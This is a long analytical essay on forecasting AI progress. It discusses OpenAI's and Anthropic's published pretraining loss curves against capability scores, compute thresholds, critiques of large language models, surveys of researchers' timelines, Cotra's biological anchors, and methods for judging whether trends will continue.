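Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss would be a poor limit by itself. He compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on an internal version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The table shows the figures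 for OpenAI's models, from Pachocki's post and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not known |

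From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, as one would expect if OpenAI built these models on nearly the same base and changed what it did afterwards. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan pointed out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Anthropic's models show the same split. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 also reports.

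The 2024 press reports are fairly consistent with these numbers. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by less than half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which fits the description of Orion as a real but smaller advance. The plateau Sutskever described was also real. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

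But most of that plateau came from OpenAI's decision not to release larger base models, so it is weak evidence that larger ones would have failed. GPT-4.5, the one OpenAI did release, had a lower loss. Many readers also wrongly concluded from the reports that AI progress itself was about to slow. Within about a year of GPT-4o, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had raised the capability score by more than twice as much as GPT-4.5's better pretraining did.

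The figures also fit poorly with the four-link argument, in which new abilities come from lower error. For at least a year, most new abilities came without any fall in loss.

### The steep fall in 2026

In 2026 pretraining loss began to fall quickly again. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, with a break between them. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

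Anthropic's curve also bends, but less sharply.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
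| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell by about 0.043 a year, more than twice as fast, between April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview also stood at 0.250, and the unreleased model of November. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the heights. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the bend is clearer at OpenAI partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

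OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing some of the research. But Pachocki reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues for a simpler version of the first explanation. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that Greg Brockman had described the model that ended this period, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used its spare compute to scale up in a few possibly overlapping steps.

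If much of the recent fall in loss was catching up, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased November model, loss would reach that range in February or March 2027 at the recent rate. At the average rate, it would enter the range in autumn 2027 and reach the lower edge in early 2028. The next few models should therefore show which rate is the better guide, unless loss is already close to its floor, which is unknown. In that case, Pachocki expects the curve to flatten even as each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability.

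### How far to trust the series

Loss per token is comparable between models only if they divide text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it tends to need fewer of them for the same text. Suppose a file of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new, and two models predict the file equally well, with a total loss of 910. The older model then has a loss of 0.91 per token and the newer one 0.96, although neither is better. If uncorrected, such a change would hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the plateau would be partly an artifact of the measurement. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

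Microsoft avoided the problem by using the same tokenizer and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said was similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For developers with other tokenizers, he suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer.

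OpenAI also concedes that its held-out set is small, though much of the noise cancels out in comparisons between models because they are all tested on the same text. A more serious limitation is that the text is all code from one company. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. The same reasoning applies to newer models to a lesser degree. If developers have been adding more and better code to the training data, loss on code will fall faster than loss on text in general.

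Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Anthropic's figures are evidence against Ord's worry, because they also show a faster fall in the same year, using a different company's data. They are weaker evidence for the size of the change, because Anthropic's bend is much gentler.

Future figures may be less trustworthy than these. If loss became the basis for a limit, developers would have a reason to make it look worse, and 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thought they could do so. For example, a developer could skip some of the small adjustments at the end of pretraining. In explaining the error in the 2020 scaling laws, Hoffmann and colleagues found that these adjustments lower the loss considerably. Reinforcement learning might make up the difference later. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so raising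 it would do a developer almost no commercial harm, whereas making a benchmark index look worse would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

### Why the capability scores did not speed up

Benchmark results did not accelerate in 2026, although an acceleration would be expected if lower loss brings new abilities. METR found no break in the ECI or in its own index of capabilities when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Scores in the first table rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, then by about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

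Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long output to work through a problem. Progress in the second skill can raise benchmark results while loss stays the same, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Both skills improve results on benchmarks that let a model write at any length. OpenAI may therefore have moved from rapid progress in using long output to rapid progress in prediction, with little change in the overall pace.

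Another possibility is that the benchmarks miss some of the gains. Pachocki argues that tests saturate and go out of date, whereas loss does not, and he cites mathematics as a case where ability changed suddenly after loss fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and "groundbreaking results" began when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz does not dispute this account, but he asks how much of the jump came from the lower loss, since everything else about the models was improving too. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so the loss series could not have forecast the mathematical results.

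A cleaner test compares models that had the same later training. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through that stage together. Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss 0.006 lower than Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 2 points higher. A lower loss is expected to go with a higher score, but the gap is small. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, which was lower than that of Opus 5.5, but its score of 175.8 was also lower.

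### Progress from smaller runs

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Grok 4 a year earlier. Kaplan explained that better algorithms now accounted for most of the growth in capabilities, so the compute used in a single run was a much worse guide to capabilities than loss. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

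Anthropic has an interest in this claim, because since June 2026 it has been asking lawmakers to lower the legal threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The claim could still be true. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2026 can achieve what took about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023. Because that rate is uncertain, the 2023 figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

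Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need vast amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending on computing, close to $10 billion in a single quarter, supports his view. But compute now lowers loss largely through experiments that find better training recipes. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer enlarges a fixed recipe, and it is little help in predicting how quickly a given amount of experimentation will improve one. Forecasters who track only the largest training run therefore miss a growing part of the process.

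### Are language models a dead end?

The strongest sceptics' arguments do not depend on a slowdown. Yann LeCun left Meta to build what he calls world models, which learn by predicting, in simplified form, what will happen next in video and other records of the physical world. He has long argued that errors must accumulate in a system that writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error the system cannot recover from, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

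The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are permanent. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back to fix it, and reinforcement learning rewards them for doing so. If a model repaired 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate would be 0.01%, and the 1,000-token answer would be correct about 90% of the time. Some models get hard problems right after writing thousands of tokens, which is difficult to reconcile with the pessimistic version of the formula.

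LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He calculated that a four-year-old child has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had been trained on, and concluded that a machine cannot learn how the physical world works from text alone. People blind from birth understand that world well, which suggests that this understanding does not depend on the amount of visual data. But robots and driverless cars have been slow to arrive, which is at least consistent with his view, and falling loss on a company's code is not evidence either way.

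Sutskever's position is milder. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research, "just with big computers". He accepted that 100 times more compute would make a difference but denied that it would transform everything, and he said the central problem was that models generalise much worse than people. Anthropic's account of 2026, in which a great deal of compute went into finding better algorithms and final training runs were modest in size, is close to what he described. It is harder to tell whether the newer models generalise better, because benchmarks mostly test the kinds of tasks that developers train on.

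In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that recent gains came from joining neural networks to symbolic tools, such as programs that run the code a model writes, much as he had recommended. He is partly right, because companies did supplement pretraining with other techniques and gained a great deal by it. But his opponents can answer that the networks learned through training when to write code and what to do with the result. Tools used during testing also can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, since loss measures a base model's unaided predictions.

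Pachocki holds nearly the opposite view to all three. He thinks that building a better predictor creates the intelligence, and that prompting and reinforcement learning mostly draw out what is already there. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss fits his view if the ability was latent in the base model, but it fits Kaplan's view equally well. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that misses much of what makes models capable, and he would expect developers to make a lot of progress with reinforcement learning alone, even if the loss stayed fixed.

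## How surprises moved the expected date of human-level AI

Each surprise since 2012 gave people who expect scaling to lead to human-level AI a reason to change their expected date. Several groups have surveyed researchers about the date, and a few forecasters have published their reasoning and revised it in public. Most of the dates have moved earlier since 2022, but some have moved later. The wording of a question can also shift the answer by decades.

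### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people a short questionnaire asking when high-level machine intelligence was likely to exist. They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the 170 people who replied gave median answers of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, because some people named very distant years.

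*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a speciality devoted to building human-level AI. The conference group's median was 2040 and the leading researchers' was 2050. Some sceptics also refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. None suggested that the missing people expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter.

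AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, began its own series of surveys in 2016 with a stricter definition and a narrower sample. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the group wrote to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences and that 352 replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

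AI Impacts combines the answers into one date. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fit a smooth curve to them that shows how that person's probability rises over time. They then average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey taken | People counted | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
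| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included GPT-2 and GPT-3. It moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

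The same respondents hardly changed their forecasts for particular achievements. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and 11 dates moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their expectations for individual tasks.

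Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts conducted the survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it found the researchers' names.

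A late-2019 survey by another group shows that forecasters don't always move to earlier dates. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). A small panel who had also answered the 2016 survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though they expected several near-term achievements sooner than before. The panel was too small for the change in the long-range date to be statistically significant.

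### How much the wording matters

The expected date for machines to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task in 2023, and 56 years later in the latest round. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that respondents might think of physical work when asked about occupations, or might imagine companies adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. The occupation group also had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering, which may have made full automation seem harder.

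Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, misread the question by describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a requirement the survey's wording rules out.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, a gap larger than the whole shift after ChatGPT. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts gave equal weight to both versions in each survey, and even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined 37-year estimate from 2022.

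Neither version is known to be more accurate, so any single headline date depends on the researchers' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data by treating the answers about tasks and occupations as two measurements of the same thing. He estimated a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A survey collects dates without the reasoning behind them. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, set out her reasoning in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation had four steps:

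1. **Requirement.** Estimate the training compute that such a system would need with the methods of 2020. She compared it in six ways with brains, genomes and evolution, and gave each comparison, or anchor, a weight.
2. **Better methods.** Reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve. She assumed it would halve every two to three years.
3. **Budget.** Estimate the compute that the largest run could buy each year. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on one run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US GDP.
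4. **Crossing.** For each year, add up the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the requirement.

| Anchor | Typical compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 10³⁴ | 30% |
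| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All the computation of animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Task length matters because a model may have to finish a task before it can learn whether it did well. Training takes much less compute if the model can learn from seconds of work, as a language model does when it predicts the next token, than if each piece of feedback takes weeks of work. Cotra left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough. Her median was about 2050.

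In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, she moved her expected date to about 2040. She had settled on a lower threshold, an AI able to automate AI research, because such an AI could quickly lead to the other capabilities. She thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. She also gave more weight to feedback, since useful systems would attract money and speed up research before the threshold was reached. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale and had sometimes progressed surprisingly fast. Only this last reason was mainly new evidence about AI, while the others came largely from further thought about the same problem.

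Cotra's growth rates have since proved too slow. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that affordable compute, measured by how much 2020 methods would need for the same result, grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. The compute used in the largest runs has grown 5-fold a year, and the central estimate for algorithmic efficiency adds another 2.5-fold, for a combined rate of about 12-fold a year. By the same measure, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If both rates held, the largest runs would pass her median requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2030.

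Compute may well not keep growing at these rates, because power and money could limit it. But fast growth makes errors in the anchors less important. At Cotra's rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by two and a half years, and at the recent rate by less than one year. It is still doubtful whether compute is the right thing to measure. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already used the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's six anchors span fourteen orders of magnitude, so biology does little to narrow down the answer.

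### Dates that moved in both directions

Metaculus forecasts can change every day. Sarma and colleagues note that the site's forecasts for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a stronger one that must also pass a robotics test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more conservative. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to do better than a professional in the top 10% in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

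In early 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI surpasses people within about two years. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged in February 2026 that progress had been slower than in the scenario and moved the likely date to between 2029 and 2032. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had moved their dates slightly earlier.

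In November the group shortened its timelines much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

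Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

### When a change of mind is predictable

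These movements raise the question of whether people could have known beforehand which way they would move. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a basic rule of probability to this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability p today and will learn something tomorrow. Then

p = Σ P(evidence) × P(event given that evidence),

where the sum covers everything the forecaster might learn. Today's probability is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance can think it at most 20% likely that their estimate will later reach 50%, because 20% of 50% already uses up the whole 10%. And if they are sure that they will be more worried about AI when they see a more capable system, they should be more worried now.

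Carlsmith was writing about the risk of catastrophe, but the rule also applies to the probability that human-level AI arrives by a fixed year. It doesn't apply to the median date, which can move predictably even if the forecaster has made no mistake. For a forecaster who thinks there is a 3% chance of arrival every year, for ever, the median is always about 23 years away, so it moves one year later with each year that passes.

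Forecasters who learn only that human-level AI has not yet arrived should slightly lower their probability that it will arrive by any given year. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ended without human-level AI and with no other news, the chance by 2047 should fall to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. A forecast date that stays the same as years pass therefore already reflects some encouraging news, and one that moves earlier reflects more.

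### Too little or too much?

People who take in only part of the news each time tend to keep revising their forecasts in the same direction, while people who overreact tend to swing back. The AI Impacts surveys suggest slow learning, since the date for every task moved earlier each time. This evidence is weak, though, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance if either direction were equally likely. Each round also had different respondents, so nobody was revising their own forecast.

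Forecasts for particular achievements are better evidence, and recently they have mostly been too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though mathematicians may need several years to check the proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast in the spring that models would complete tasks of three to three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that a model had already reached three hours in April.

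Todd, who has argued since 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, also explains his own forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is sensible when a trend is uncertain, but it makes forecasts too low whenever the new trend continues. He admits he may have forecast company revenue too high. He also notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

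The AI Futures case may be different. Their model gave the speed-up only a 4% chance, so the fact that it seems to have happened is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. If 4% was a fair starting point, and METR was five times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it was not, the chance that it was real rises only to 17%. If METR was 20 times as likely, the chance rises to 45%. Lifland and colleagues instead based several of their new forecasts on the model paths that matched METR's estimate, although METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

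The forecasters answer that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong, which makes it a poor starting point, and that other methods support their current view. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. But all these methods rely heavily on evidence from inside AI companies over a short period, so they could share the same error.

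Sarma and colleagues see the earlier dates from surveys, prediction platforms and compute models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods do differ, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. Forecasters also still disagree about what the surprises mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was about 2031 when forecasters were predicting 2025 results, with Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is several decades away. Both camps predicted the 2025 results about equally well, so those results don't show which is right.

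### Whether past hype is a reason to discount

The long record of failed predictions might justify discounting any new one. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that such predictions carry little information.

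The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing, guessed in 1962 that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date.

Muehlhauser (2016) studied this history for Open Philanthropy and found the pattern less convincing. A later version of Armstrong and Sotala's collection contained 65 forecasts, about 70% of them from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one writer's interviews from 2011 and 2012. A different search might have found quite different dates. People who expected slow progress may also have had little reason to publish forecasts.

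He also found that later writers had exaggerated the early hype. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in many jobs. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising human-level intelligence within three to eight years, but he denied having said it. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level computing within 20 years, 32% within 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first group was wrong, and so was almost all of the second, but the poll does not show widespread hype. Muehlhauser thinks that the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

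The best reply to the argument from past hype is therefore that it rests on a small and skewed record. Clustering at 25 years doesn't prove irrationality either, as the forecaster with the constant 3% shows. A blanket discount also loses what the old critics got right. Muehlhauser was most impressed by Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Dreyfus explained what was wrong with particular methods, which was far more useful to a forecaster than knowing that earlier predictions had failed.

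### Whether having been right before is a reason to trust

For decades, deep learning researchers heard that neural networks could not do certain things, and then the networks did them. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor write that researchers who have won such arguments tend to treat the next doubt as the view of uninformed outsiders who will soon be proved wrong.

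Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scaling succeeded in Sutton's examples but deny that this success carries over to newer problems. The old obstacles were technical, mainly too little data and compute, while many of the new ones also involve people and institutions. Sutton's examples all came from fields where the right answer is usually clear. When a team of data scientists worked on car loans, they struggled even to define what their program should predict. Researchers are also used to fields such as online advertising, where mistakes do little harm, so they often treat a problem as solved once a benchmark score is high enough. The slow arrival of driverless cars and the continued need for radiologists fit this account well.

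Part of their argument has held up poorly. They listed language alongside chess as a highly circumscribed field, but a commenter objected that only some language tasks are like that. If the commenter was right, ChatGPT and its successors succeeded well outside the fields to which Narayanan and Kapoor limited the optimists' case. They also dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as out of touch with reality and declined to argue the point. That dismissal looks much weaker now that the date by which surveyed researchers expect machines to do every task has moved 18 years earlier since 2022.

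The optimists' best reply is that a track record should count in proportion to how closely the new question resembles the old ones. Since 2021, people who expected rapid gains on well-defined problems have usually been right, which is good evidence about similar problems. It is much weaker evidence about when machines will take over jobs, where the same optimism has failed before. Estimating when human-level AI will arrive requires both kinds of forecast, which may partly explain why surveyed researchers give such different dates for tasks and occupations.

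## Testing whether a current trend will continue

Most recent forecasts of human-level AI extend a measured trend. No quantity can grow exponentially forever, so every such trend will eventually slow. A forecaster needs to know whether it will slow before or after the forecast date, but can seldom tell from the trend's own data.

### Exponentials and S-curves

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Its standard formula is the logistic function

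x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time at which x reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so x is very nearly K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt). That is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling appears only in the product K·e^(−r·t₀), so a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later give the same early curve.

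The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |

The two S-curves differ by 6% after six years and by a factor of 25 after fifteen. Few measurements in AI are precise enough to detect a 6% difference. OpenAI, for example, aimed only to get its 2018 estimates of training compute right within a factor of two or three.

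A trend's current slope is a weak guide to whether it will continue. A quantity x on a logistic curve with ceiling K has a relative growth rate of r(1 − x/K), so at a tenth of its ceiling it is growing only 10% more slowly than at the start. A 12-month doubling time would have lengthened to about 13 months. The slowdown becomes obvious only when the quantity is within a few doublings of the ceiling, which is too late for most forecasts.

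A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve. This is easy for a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%, or the cost of a training run, which cannot exceed the world's economic output, but nobody knows a comparable ceiling for AI ability. One method can also take over as another levels off, as when companies turned from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning, and several S-curves in succession can look like one long exponential.

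The choice of scale also matters. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Without one, he thinks, nobody can settle whether AI progress is exponential or stalling. Two popular measures support his argument. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, while the best score on Epoch AI's ECI has risen roughly linearly, though both measures cover largely the same models. His objection matters less for forecasts of a measure itself, since extending the ECI trend to predict next year's score doesn't require deciding how much improvement a point represents.

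### A rule from the trend's age

When the data say little about the end of a trend, its age gives a rough starting point. A trend tends to last about as long again as it has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the rule in *Nature* in 1993. Suppose a trend lasts for a total time T, and someone comes across it at age a, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in its life. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least y longer if T is greater than a + y, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + y). So

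P(at least y longer) = a / (a + y).

Setting y equal to a gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The middle half of the distribution runs from a third of the age to three times the age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By the rule, it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

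The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, which is often false for trends in AI because people publish a chart when the trend looks most striking. OpenAI's chart of training compute ended with AlphaGo Zero, its most extreme point. The trend was about five and a half years old, so under the rule it had slightly better than even odds of lasting the five more years that Brockman expected, but it broke almost at once. The rule also leaves out everything known about causes. Carey's calculation of when the trend would become unaffordable used much more information and set a firmer limit.

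The formula is still a useful check on young trends. It gives a seven-year-old trend an 88% chance of lasting another year and a one-year-old trend a 50% chance. But the result depends on when the trend began, and forecasters often disagree about that.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known example is METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and many people first took the case for rapid progress seriously after seeing the graph.

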